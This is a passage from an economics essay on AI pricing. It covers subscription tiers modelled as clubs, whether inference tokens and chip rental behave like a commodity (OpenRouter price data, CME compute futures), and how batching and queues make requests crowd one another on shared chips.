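The light plan is cheapest for customers who need less than one million tokens, the middle plan for those who need between one million and 13 million, and the heavy plan for those who need more. Customers can therefore choose the plan that suits them without telling the seller how much they will use. Bergemann and colleagues write in their abstract that more intensive users face higher markups, but by their own formula the markup on tokens falls as use rises, and heavy users pay more through the fee.

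The menu excludes everyone whose $\theta$ is below one third, or five ninths of potential customers in the example. All of them would have bought some tokens at cost, so this is the same kind of waste as when a monopolist charges 110 dollars for a 20-dollar service.

Real price lists look similar. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview from the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin points to Anthropic, whose plans ran from $20 to $200 a month and gave every paying user the same family of models but different amounts of compute. OpenAI reserved its advanced reasoning for a $200 tier. Developers connecting their own software to a model paid a flat price per token and no fixed fee, which Smolin takes as a sign that the firms were putting growth before profit.

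A subscription fee is not evidence that AI is a club good. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, every token costs the firm the same to produce, so users don't crowd one another, and the firm charges the fee only to raise profit. In Buchanan's theory of clubs, members' dues pay for a shared facility, such as a swimming pool. A 20-dollar AI subscription could be either kind of fee, or a mix of both.

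Resale threatens the profit-raising kind. A customer on the heavy plan in the table can buy another million tokens for $1 and sell them for $1.50 to somebody on the light plan, who would otherwise pay $2. If enough people did this, the lighter plans would have no buyers. Firms respond by controlling how members use what they buy. Tan and colleagues report that programmers generally have to use a coding subscription inside the firm's own software, and that reaching the best models from an open-source tool costs several times as much. Some resale is legitimate, as when Quora's Poe and GitHub's Copilot sell monthly budgets that subscribers can spend on models from several developers.

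Resale can also hurt the other members, even when every plan has a fixed allowance. A gym sells far more memberships than it has treadmills because most members rarely come. If members could rent out their unused hours, the gym would be full every evening.

### Members who differ

Buchanan assumes that all members are alike, but an AI firm's subscribers differ in how much they use the service. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 subscribers each send 20 times as many requests as each of the others. Under a flat fee, they account for 69 per cent of the traffic but pay 10 per cent of the fees. If the firm charged by the request, a light user would pay about 34 dollars a month towards the million-dollar rent and a heavy user about 690. A firm that prefers a flat fee can cap usage, as subscription plans do.

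Charging by use is harder for AI than for swimming because neither the provider nor the customer knows in advance how long an answer will be. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) models a provider that sells capacity before it knows how much each request will use. If the provider accepts too many long requests early, it may have no room later for customers who would pay more. The paper proposes a menu on which each item specifies a model, a maximum length and a price.

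Customers may not be able to check the meter either. Many models work through a problem in hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and users pay for text they never see. The swimming club avoids this problem because members know how often they swam. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng, 2026) compares billing methods using measurements of quality, speed and token use on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Metered prices can encourage a supplier to generate too much, while a fixed price per service can lead it to skimp on worthwhile computation. Metering is better for society only when the extra computation is worth more than it costs.

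Another answer is to give different members different clubs. Berglas and Pines proved that separate clubs are usually better than mixed ones if members care only about how crowded a facility is. Suppose two identical clubs each have heavy and light users, and one heavy user from the first club trades places with 20 light users from the second who together create the same traffic. Nobody's wait changes, but each club now has a different mix of members and can adjust its facility to suit them. Some members gain and nobody loses, so the two identical mixed clubs cannot have been the best arrangement.

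AI firms partly follow this advice when they offer a small, fast model beside a large, slow one. But the theorem has exceptions. Berglas and Pines accept that drivers with different tastes may still do best to share a highway when a larger road is much cheaper per car. In *Tastes, Skills, and Local Public Goods*, Brueckner considers people with different skills who are more productive together, and finds that separate clubs are still likely to be best if that effect is weak or tastes differ greatly. AI firms have another reason to mix customers, because one cluster can serve subscribers in Tokyo and New York, who are busy at different hours.

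### Competing clubs

Buchanan developed his theory for clubs whose members supply the good themselves. Berglas and Pines showed that firms selling access can supply it just as well if the best club size is finite, owners can exclude people, and the population divides into a whole number of clubs of that size.

The mechanism is a charge equal to the cost of the crowding each member causes, which economists call a congestion toll. In the worked example, a club of 10,000 charges each member 100 dollars and collects 1 million, which covers the cost of the facility. A club of 5,000 would charge 50 dollars each, collect 250,000 and lose money. A club of 20,000 would charge 200 dollars each and collect 4 million, and the profit would lead someone to open another club. Profits and losses push clubs towards the best size without anyone calculating it.

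Scotchmer (1985), in *Two-Tier Pricing of Shared Facilities in a Free-Entry Equilibrium*, models firms that set both a membership price and a price per visit. When many firms compete, the membership price becomes small, so she treats it as a measure of market power. The market also ends up with at most one firm fewer than the efficient number. By her measure, a large subscription fee that buys no extra use suggests that a firm faces little competition. This is consistent with Smolin's prediction that customers who value AI least will switch to cheap open models, forcing the premium firm to cut its mid-range prices.

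The condition about whole numbers matters because clubs can be unstable without it. If 25,000 people want to swim and the best club has 10,000 members, three equal clubs cost each person about 203 dollars. Any 10,000 of them could leave, form their own club and pay 200 dollars each, and the people left behind would then try to win some of them back. Scotchmer (1997), in *On price-taking equilibria in club economies with nonanonymous crowding*, points out that a competitive equilibrium therefore typically does not exist when anyone can start a club. Equilibrium can also fail because the best clubs may need a different mix of people from the one in the population. An approximate equilibrium always exists, though, and the problem nearly vanishes for large populations. If 2,505,000 people shared 250 clusters, the extra 5,000 would add a fraction of a cent to each person's cost.

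These results apply to companies that host the same open model on many clusters, since each cluster is tiny compared with the market, but not to model developers, because the optimal club for a model includes everyone. A congestion toll pays for the cluster but raises nothing for training. In the narrow sense, it would be most efficient to have a single developer, but that developer would have no competitor to hold its prices down.

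A second developer adds more to each subscriber's bill when there are fewer subscribers. If training a model costs 20 million dollars a month and ten million subscribers are split evenly between two such models instead of sharing one, the training charge per subscriber rises from 2 dollars to 4. A monopolist could easily overcharge by more than those 2 extra dollars. For a specialised model with the same training cost but only 100,000 subscribers, the charge would rise from 200 dollars to 400, and those subscribers might do better with one developer and a limit on its prices.

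## The case that AI is a rival commodity

Software developers who connect their programs to an AI model usually pay a price per million tokens and no membership fee. People who call AI a commodity start with these customers. The tokens they buy, like the chip time used to produce them, are private goods. Whether they are also a commodity depends on how far buyers treat different suppliers' tokens as interchangeable, which prices and sales records show.

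### Ninety sellers

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models from many companies. Developers who use OpenRouter can change models without building a new connection, or let it choose a supplier by price and speed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matches OpenRouter's prices and token counts with models' scores on an index of eight ability tests. It also uses records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which show how much of each model individual firms bought.

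Training a model and running it are separate businesses. A *closed* model, whose maker keeps the weights private, is sold only by the maker and any cloud companies it has contracts with. Anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the newcomers hosted open models. Some open models had more than 20 hosts, although 137 had only one.

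Hosts of open models compete on price. In a typical week they changed 5.5 per cent of those prices, while sellers of closed models changed 1.8 per cent of theirs. Weighted by tokens sold, the shares were 10.5 and 0.9 per cent. Most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, and their successors often launch at the same price, as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

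Prices have also fallen steeply. Within two years, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, the best of 2023, dropped by a factor of about 1,000. And open models are far cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores. To measure the discount, Demirer and colleagues related the logarithm of each model's price to its score, its age, its maker and whether its weights were open. Openness lowered the logarithm by about 2, so an open model costs

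$$e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

times as much as a closed model with the same score. That is a discount of about 87 per cent, which means that the closed model costs 7.4 times as much. In the 2026 version of the paper for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the discount at about 90 per cent.

The discount is better evidence of competition than the thousandfold fall in price, because better chips and more efficient models would make a given level of ability cheaper even if a single company sold every token. The discount is what one would expect if hosts with no training costs to recover were undercutting one another.

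Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data and found that open models usually matched the best closed ones on benchmarks within three to six months, and that the delay was shrinking. In its most ambitious form, the commodity view holds that many hosts will sell today's best abilities at close to cost within half a year, so customers who pay extra for a leading model are paying only to get those abilities sooner. A memo leaked from Google in 2023 had already argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models.

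### What a million tokens buys

A million tokens is a less standard quantity than a tonne of wheat. Each family of models cuts text into tokens in its own way, so the same article can be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another. Sellers also charge different prices for different kinds of token. Demirer and colleagues list four: the prompt a customer sends, the text the model writes in reply, hidden reasoning, and stored prompts that a customer reuses. Across the market, the median price for written tokens was three times the price for prompt tokens.

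None of this rules out a commodity market, since crude oil also comes in grades and traders quote a price for each. The harder problem is that two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. Suppose one model costs 1 dollar per million tokens and uses 30,000 to fix a bug, while another costs 5 dollars per million and uses 4,000. The fix costs 3 cents with the first model and 2 cents with the second. The 87 per cent discount is on prompt tokens, so the discount on finished work could be larger or smaller.

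### Futures on chip rent

Chip time is easier to standardise, because an hour on a given type of chip is much the same whoever owns it. In August 2026 the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced futures contracts on rental prices for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Futures contracts set a price now for a trade settled later, and farmers, airlines and power companies use them to protect themselves against price changes.

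CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms for trading futures on computing power. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running day and night for an average month, and traders can buy contracts for any of the next 36 months. Contracts settle in cash rather than chips, based on an index of hourly rents published by Silicon Data, which tracks the chip market. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the value of a contract by $7.30.

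Suppose a start-up expects to rent 100 H100s for a month, or 73,000 GPU-hours. If the futures price is 3 dollars an hour (an invented figure), the start-up can buy 100 contracts to cover those hours. If the index settles at 3.50 dollars, the contracts pay 36,500 dollars, which covers the rise in its rent. If the index settles at 2.50 dollars, the start-up loses 36,500 dollars on the contracts but saves the same amount on rent. Either way it spends about 219,000 dollars, so it can budget for that amount in advance.

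The protection works only if the start-up's own rent moves with the index. If the index settles at 3.50 dollars but the start-up's provider charges 3.80, the start-up must pay another 21,900 dollars. This is a real risk because, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), rents vary by chip, location and contract terms, and companies negotiate many of the largest deals in private. Other commodities have the same problem to some degree. The benchmark price for American natural gas is the price at one pipeline junction in Louisiana, and a buyer in Boston can pay much more.

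CME Group's two compute futures contracts did not start trading on 5 October 2026 as planned. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, extended its review of both to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and a public consultation on all such products. In August CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking permission for their own compute futures in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

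The plans show that exchanges expect to earn fees from trading compute, which is weaker evidence than a busy market would be. CME's announcement attributes sharp swings in compute prices to explosive demand, and such swings give companies a reason to want the contracts. But in the same announcement Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, says that two companies buying the same chip capacity could for years "pay wildly different prices" without knowing who had the better deal. In a working commodity market, identical goods sell at nearly the same price. The CFTC also counts opaque pricing among the obstacles to a mature market, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), a law firm's summary of the consultation. If the index gives buyers a figure to bargain with, the futures could help create such a market, much as Chicago's grain traders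 made wheat easier to trade by agreeing on grades in the 1850s.

### Identical weights, different prices

Hosted open models should be the easiest tokens to treat as interchangeable, since every host downloads the same file. Yet their prices differ widely. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread for each model by dividing the standard deviation of its hosts' prices by the average price. For closed models the result was close to zero. For open ones it went as high as 1.7 in some cases. (If four hosts charged 1 dollar and a fifth charged 6, it would be about 1.)

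Prices for the same model differ partly because hosts offer different service. About 14 per cent of hosts generated text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts tended to charge more. Some hosts may also limit how much text the model can take in, or store its weights with less precision. Lower precision saves chip time but can make the answers worse, and customers cannot easily tell. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found the price spread surprisingly large for technically identical models.

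They then estimated how customers respond when one host of an open model changes its price relative to the others. They compared daily sales within each model, allowing for each host's usual popularity. The *price elasticity* was −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells about 12 per cent more tokens and earns about 1 per cent more revenue. Customers respond far less than in a wheat market, where a farmer who charges 10 per cent more than everyone else sells nothing.

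The estimate is hard to take at face value as a description of the long run. A seller facing a constant elasticity of size $\varepsilon$ earns the most by setting its price at

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of serving one more token. With $\varepsilon$ at 1.11, the best price is about ten times cost. It is difficult to believe that twenty hosts of the same file could all keep charging that much without one of them, or a newcomer, undercutting the rest. More likely, few developers change hosts on the day a price moves, and many more do so over a few months. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, and at 1.5 the formula gives a price of three times cost.

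Demirer and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's software chooses the host for customers who do not name one, and that it takes price into account. Some of the measured response to price therefore comes from the software, and the customers' own response may be weaker still.

They mainly wanted to know whether cheaper tokens would increase total spending on AI. They concluded that cheaper tokens would not do so in the short run, because customers respond less when the price of all tokens changes than when one host changes its price and they can switch to another.

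### Paying seven times as much

The discount on open models also counts against the commodity view. If buyers treated tokens from equally capable models as interchangeable, nobody would pay 7.4 times as much for a closed one, and sellers of closed models would have to cut prices or lose customers. Neither happened in 2025. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open ones, and took more than 95 per cent of the revenue.

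Demirer and colleagues report that the open-model share varied more within the year. They write in their introduction that open models stayed below 30 per cent of tokens, but their weekly figures show the share rising from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, when capable open models such as DeepSeek's were gaining users. By December it was back at 25 per cent. They attribute the fall to popular new closed models, above all Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap programming model from Elon Musk's xAI.

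Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one scored higher and cost less. Moving all that use to the better open model would have cut the average price by more than 70 per cent. They estimate that this would have saved 24.8 billion dollars across the whole market in 2025, and their other methods give between 20.1 and 48.3 billion. The total is scaled up from data on OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 per cent of the market, so it depends heavily on OpenRouter's customers being typical.

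OpenRouter's users may well not be representative of the wider market. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly young firms building apps, and nearly half of recent tokens went to programming. Developers who sign up to a marketplace for comparing models probably switch more readily than a bank with a contract, so the wider market may be even less like a commodity market than OpenRouter is. But the data exclude firms that run open models on their own machines, so open models' true share of use is higher than their share on OpenRouter.

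The 24.8 billion dollars is a saving only if the benchmarks measure everything that customers care about, which Nagle and Yue do not claim. They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models might explain why customers choose closed models, but they cannot separate these explanations. If customers stay with closed models because switching is a nuisance, better software could turn the leading models into commodities quite quickly. If closed models do the work better in ways that tests miss, easier switching would change little.

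Most OpenRouter customers did not move to the open model that looked like the best bargain, but their behaviour in 2025 suggests that the nuisance of switching was not the main reason. The ten most used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o were hardly affected. Moving between two versions of Claude may be easier than moving to another company's model, but customers did that too. When Grok Code Fast 1 appeared in August, it quickly took a large share from both Google and Anthropic.

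Customers also spent the savings from falling prices on better models. The average price paid for prompt tokens stayed close to 1 dollar per million throughout 2025, although the cost of any given level of ability was dropping fast, and the median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Many AI customers seem to raise their requirements as soon as they can afford to, unlike a miller, who buys the cheapest wheat that meets the specification.

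In December, nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best available scored above 0.7. Customers paid an average of 17 cents per million prompt tokens for translation and 1.40 dollars for search-engine marketing. Many models are good enough for translation, so buyers there ought to care least about whose tokens they get. Yet translation was the most concentrated category, roughly as if one model did 89 per cent of the work and another did the rest. This could be because buyers all find the same cheapest adequate model, as buyers of a commodity would, or because one model is noticeably better at languages.

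In the Azure records, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and by June 2025 most of those that used several put over 90 per cent of their tokens through a single one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms use second models mainly to experiment. This is only limited evidence that models are not interchangeable. A household buys all its electricity from one company without thinking that company's electricity is special, and Azure's customers were choosing mostly among OpenAI's models.

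### Where the commodity ends

Chip time is the closest to a commodity in AI. An H100 does the same work whoever owns it, and the remaining differences in rent come from location, contract length and secrecy, which other commodity markets also handle. Hosted open models are the next closest. Anyone with chips can sell the same weights, but customers still have to judge a host's speed and reliability, and they were slow to respond to lower prices in 2025. On this evidence, the leading closed models are not commodities, because customers paid several times more for them than for open models with equal scores, and their makers rarely had to change prices.

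If the leading models become commodities, prices should change before market shares do. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would have to cut the price of a current model within weeks of an open model matching it, instead of keeping the launch price until a successor is ready. The 7.4-to-1 price ratio between closed and open models with equal scores would shrink towards 1. Customers would switch providers when prices changed, not only when a better model came out. Open models catching up faster would not be enough, since customers who always want the newest model would keep paying for it even if each one led for only a month.

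Futures on tokens would be a stricter test. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, asked the CFTC in October 2026 to allow contracts on the price of inference tokens as well as on chip rents, EconoTimes reported. Whoever writes such a contract must decide whose tokens count. An index of one open model's price across its hosts would be fairly easy to define. If an index mixed Claude, GPT and Gemini tokens, it would only protect a company that depends on Claude if the three models' prices moved together, which is unlikely until customers are willing to switch between them.

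## How much one user's requests take from another's

One more request barely affects other users when the chips have spare capacity, but it takes time from them once the chips are busy enough. The load at which this happens depends on how the chips process requests.

### From prompt to answer

A model's weights have to sit in the memory of the chips that run it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, calculates how long each step of inference takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, which is more than one chip can hold, so they are split across a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Everyone whose requests go to that rack shares the same copy.

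The rack answers a request in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read all the weights from memory again, along with the results stored for that request, and then do a fairly small calculation. Prefill is limited mostly by how fast the chips can calculate, and decode by how fast they can read from memory.

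Sharing pays because of all that reading. One pass through the weights takes this rack about 0.87 milliseconds, whether it yields one token for a single user or one token each for 500 users. Providers therefore group requests into a *batch* and move them forward together. Take a batch of $B$ requests, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Fetching the data takes 869 milliseconds for a thousand passes through the weights, plus half a millisecond per request for its stored results. The calculations take 1.5 milliseconds per request. The two kinds of work can overlap, because chips that are waiting for data to write one batch's answers can meanwhile calculate on the next batch's prompts. The time for a batch is therefore whichever is longer:

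$$t = \max(869 + 0.5B,\; 1.5B) \text{ milliseconds.}$$

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch (seconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Share of a newcomer's tokens that the others lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,088 | 5% |
| 400 | 1.07 | 374,000 | 935 | 19% |
| 800 | 1.27 | 630,000 | 788 | 32% |
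| 1,000 | 1.50 | 667,000 | 667 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 667,000 | 333 | 100% |

The last column, calculated from the formula, measures rivalry. A request that joins a batch of 100 gets about 1,088 tokens per second, and the other 100 users together lose about 59 tokens per second. Above 869 requests, the chips have no spare computing power, so the rack's output stops rising and every token a new user gets is one that another user would have had.

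Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's maximum output by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens per second, after fitting its model to 111 test runs on real hardware. Moonshot serves its Kimi K2.6 to customers at about 35 tokens per second each.

Output stops rising at fewer requests when prompts are longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, which Epoch AI treats as typical of coding agents, it stops rising at 130 requests instead of 869.

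Long requests also take up more memory, because the stored results have to stay on the chips until the answer is complete. *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for planning how many chips a service needs. In its model, an A100, an older Nvidia chip, has room for 128 requests at once if each can be up to 8,192 tokens long, but only 16 if each can be up to 65,536. A programmer who loads a large body of code into one conversation can therefore use as much memory as eight people asking ordinary questions.

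### One chip under rising load

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured what this does to costs. Patil ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a rented H100 and sent it requests at seven different rates. Each had a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer. Six of the rates show the pattern:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens (dollars) | Median wait for the first token (seconds) |
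|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 2.56 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 3.75 |

The chip costs 6.98 dollars an hour, whether or not it is busy. At one request per second it produces about 920,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 7.60 dollars. At 25 requests per second, the cost per token is a twentieth of that, and the typical user waits less than a tenth of a second longer. Up to that rate, new users make the service cheaper for everyone and barely slow it down. Beyond it, the cost hardly falls and the wait grows to several seconds.

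The chip's top speed was 6,238 tokens per second, or about 24 of these requests per second, so in the last three rows requests arrived faster than the chip could finish them. The waits in those rows would have been longer if each run hadn't stopped after 500 requests. If requests kept arriving at 50 per second, the queue would keep growing.

Patil repeated the test with two larger models, each at two levels of numerical precision. At one request per second, the cost per token was 17.5 to 36.3 times its lowest level. Real services should cost less, because Patil used random text and switched off a feature that saves work on repeated prompts. But the curve should have a similar shape elsewhere, because that shape comes mainly from spreading a fixed rent over more tokens.

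An operator that promises fast answers has to stop adding requests well before the cost reaches its lowest point. Patil set limits of 0.3 seconds for the first token and 0.05 seconds for each later one, and required 99 per cent of requests to meet them. At the cheapest load that met this requirement, the cost was 13 to 91 per cent above the lowest possible, depending on the model. A service for people waiting at a screen therefore reaches its capacity while the chip could still do more work.

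### Queues before the chips are full

Requests arrive at random and vary in length, so some have to wait even when the chips have spare capacity on average. Chen and colleagues use a standard approximation for the wait that only one request in a hundred exceeds:

$$W = \frac{P}{k\mu(1-\rho)} \cdot \frac{1+v}{2} \cdot \ln 100.$$

Here $k$ chips each complete $\mu$ requests per second, $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use, $P$ is the chance that an arriving request has to wait at all, and $v$ is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their average. Raising use from 50 to 90 per cent of capacity makes the first fraction five times larger, before counting the rise in $P$. If the service times have a standard deviation three times their average, $v$ is 9 and the wait is ten times as long as it would be if every request took equally long.

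Even this formula can be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s serving coding agents, with invented traffic in which requests took between 10 and 300 seconds. The chips were only about 30 per cent busy, and the formula predicted no trouble. But in the simulation, the slowest one per cent of requests waited more than 1.05 seconds for the first token, against a target of one second, because long requests held memory for minutes and blocked the ones behind them. Adding one chip and reserving two for short requests cut the 99th-percentile wait to 0.017 seconds for short requests and 0.147 seconds for long ones, and raised the cost by 4 per cent.

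Larger services need less slack because random peaks partly cancel out. In the same simulator, with more ordinary business traffic, 25 requests per second needed 4 H100s and 400 needed 23, so sixteen times the traffic took less than six times the chips. Most of that saving comes at small scale. Doubling traffic from 200 to 400 requests per second nearly doubled the number of chips, from 12 to 23. A small operator with one half-empty machine can add users at almost no extra cost, but a large one that keeps matching its chips to its traffic has to pay for more hardware for nearly every extra user. For the large operator, capacity is much like a rival commodity, even when users notice no crowding.

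### Paying for a smaller batch

McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model a seller whose customers differ in how much they mind waiting. For a batch of $B$ requests with prompts of $x$ tokens and answers of $y$ tokens, the delay on a given kind of chip is

$$L = \underbrace{ax^2 + bx + c}_{\text{prefill}} + \underbrace{y\,(d + eB + fBx)}_{\text{decode}}.$$

Prefill time does not depend on batch size, because the serving software processes prompts one at a time. In decode, $d$ is the fixed time per token, mostly spent reading the weights. The terms with $B$ are the delay that requests in the batch cause one another, which is greater when prompts are long.

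McDougall and Sankaralingam estimated the six coefficients for Llama3-70B on the H100 and the newer B200, using batches of 1 to 64 requests and prompts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The formula accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in timings on each chip. However, they call the timings "measured" in the main text but simulated in the appendix, so the close fit may show only that the formula matches their simulator.

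With their coefficients for the H100, a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer takes 6.3 seconds alone and 8.8 seconds in a batch of 64. In their model, the seller's cost per request is the rent for the time the batch takes, divided by the number of requests in it. On an eight-chip cluster that rents for $18.32 an hour, that is 3.2 cents alone and 0.07 cents in the batch, so a customer who accepts 2.5 more seconds of waiting costs 1/46 as much to serve.

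The formula overstates the saving because it counts a single prompt reading for the whole batch. If the chips read prompts one at a time, 64 of them take about 21 seconds. Counting a separate reading for each request cuts the saving to about fourteenfold. The saving is still large, which is why a seller would want to know which of its customers are in a hurry.

The seller in the model learns which customers are urgent by offering both a slower chip and the faster B200, whose cluster costs the seller 66 per cent more per hour. Urgent customers prefer small batches, where the B200's speed advantage is greatest. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's illustration, the B200 is 1.5 times as fast for a single request but only 1.2 times as fast in a batch of 64. If the gain from upgrading rises with a customer's urgency, the seller can set prices at which urgent customers choose the B200 and patient ones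 choose the cheaper chip.

They tested this condition in 105 configurations, which differed in how much customers valued longer prompts and answers, how long they would wait and how much they would pay. It held in 87 of them (83 per cent). Fifteen of the 18 failures involved the customers least willing to pay. Berglas and Pines's theorem about separate clubs for light and heavy users suggests that some sorting of this kind would occur in competitive markets too.

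The evidence on profit is thinner. McDougall and Sankaralingam report that two tiers earn 26 to 66 per cent more than the better single tier, but those figures come from one configuration with customers who would wait 30 to 100 seconds. When the same customers would wait only 10 seconds, two tiers earned 20 per cent less. When customers would pay ten times as much, the gain was at most 1.5 per cent and usually negative. The model also has no queues, so it covers crowding inside a batch but not what happens when the batch is full.

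### Competition for chips between firms

A provider whose chips are all in use can rent more, which shifts the crowding from its own customers to other firms. How much that matters depends on whether there are spare chips worldwide.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could have produced 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025 if they had all served Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, they could have produced 500 million. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year.

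To estimate demand, it took reports of token use by Apple's and Meta's staff and assumed that every software engineer in the world who works with AI daily uses it as heavily. That gave between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The number of tokens processed by Google and other providers has been growing about tenfold a year.

If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would rise about 2.9-fold each year. With long prompts and the highest demand figure, there is already a shortage. With short prompts and the lowest figure, it is more than four years away. Epoch AI stresses that it does not know how large the models behind today's demand are, and that people may switch to smaller models as those improve. The range is too wide to give much idea of when a shortage would come, but it shows how much depends on the length of requests. Long coding sessions could use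 up the capacity of chips that could easily handle chat.

The supply of computing power cannot catch up with demand quickly. Lennart Heim, a cofounder of Epoch AI who used to lead compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, explained why in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Software companies are used to growing a hundredfold at short notice, but TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, will not build factories that might stand half empty. Sales of the gas turbines needed to power data centres had been flat for a decade before AI companies wanted many more. Memory chips are scarce too. AI companies also hesitate to overbuild because they would be left paying for data centres that nobody uses. Over a few months, the stock of chips is close to fixed, so one firm can get more only if another gets less.

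The leading AI companies can still take over a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest did other jobs, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built for itself, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic started from 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could not grow much faster than chip production.

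### Training, research and serving

Training is only part of what competes with users for a company's chips. Heim thinks the useful division is between research and serving customers, and cites reports that research took about 60 per cent of AI companies' compute. Training runs around the clock, while user demand peaks when people are awake.

One product can also crowd out another. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, as its coding tool Codex grew to four million developers a week. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, makes more than half its money from renting out compute, while Musk sidelines internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

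Researchers can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle. At three in the morning a provider's batches may be half empty, and one more request slows nobody down. But the provider could run the night's traffic on fewer racks and lend the others to its researchers. Every few hundred extra requests then keep one more rack from research, and future users get the next model a little later or a little worse.

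### Telling whether capacity is short

An operator can measure how full its chips are by dividing the tokens they produce by the most they could produce. By this measure, Patil's H100 was 4 per cent full at one request per second and 40 per cent full at ten. Nvidia's monitoring tool also reports a utilisation figure, but that is the share of time the chip is doing any work, so a single request can keep it high. Even an average of the first measure can mislead, as it did for Chen and colleagues' fleet of coding agents.

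Customers can time how long a service takes to return its first token, though they cannot see the provider's chips. If the service responds as fast at midday as at midnight, the provider probably has spare capacity, unless it is protecting its speed by other means. Heim lists several ways for a company to limit how much compute its users consume, including usage caps and sending easy questions to a smaller model. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. They got fewer answers, though each may have arrived as quickly as before.

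Rents show whether chips are scarce across the industry. Epoch AI reports that they rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that by late November they were below their autumn peaks, although a B200 still cost 48 per cent more to rent than in late August. Rents can rise even when some firms have more chips than they need. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet machines they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

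## Prices, queues and usage limits when capacity is short

When an AI provider's chips are fully used, it can let requests queue, raise prices to reduce demand, or limit how much each customer may send. Economists developed the case for charging more at busy times by studying roads and waiting lines. The right congestion charge is tiny when a service is half empty and very large when it is nearly full. AI companies have only begun to charge this way, and in 2026 the best-known ones relied mostly on usage limits, which they changed several times.

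### From roads to computers

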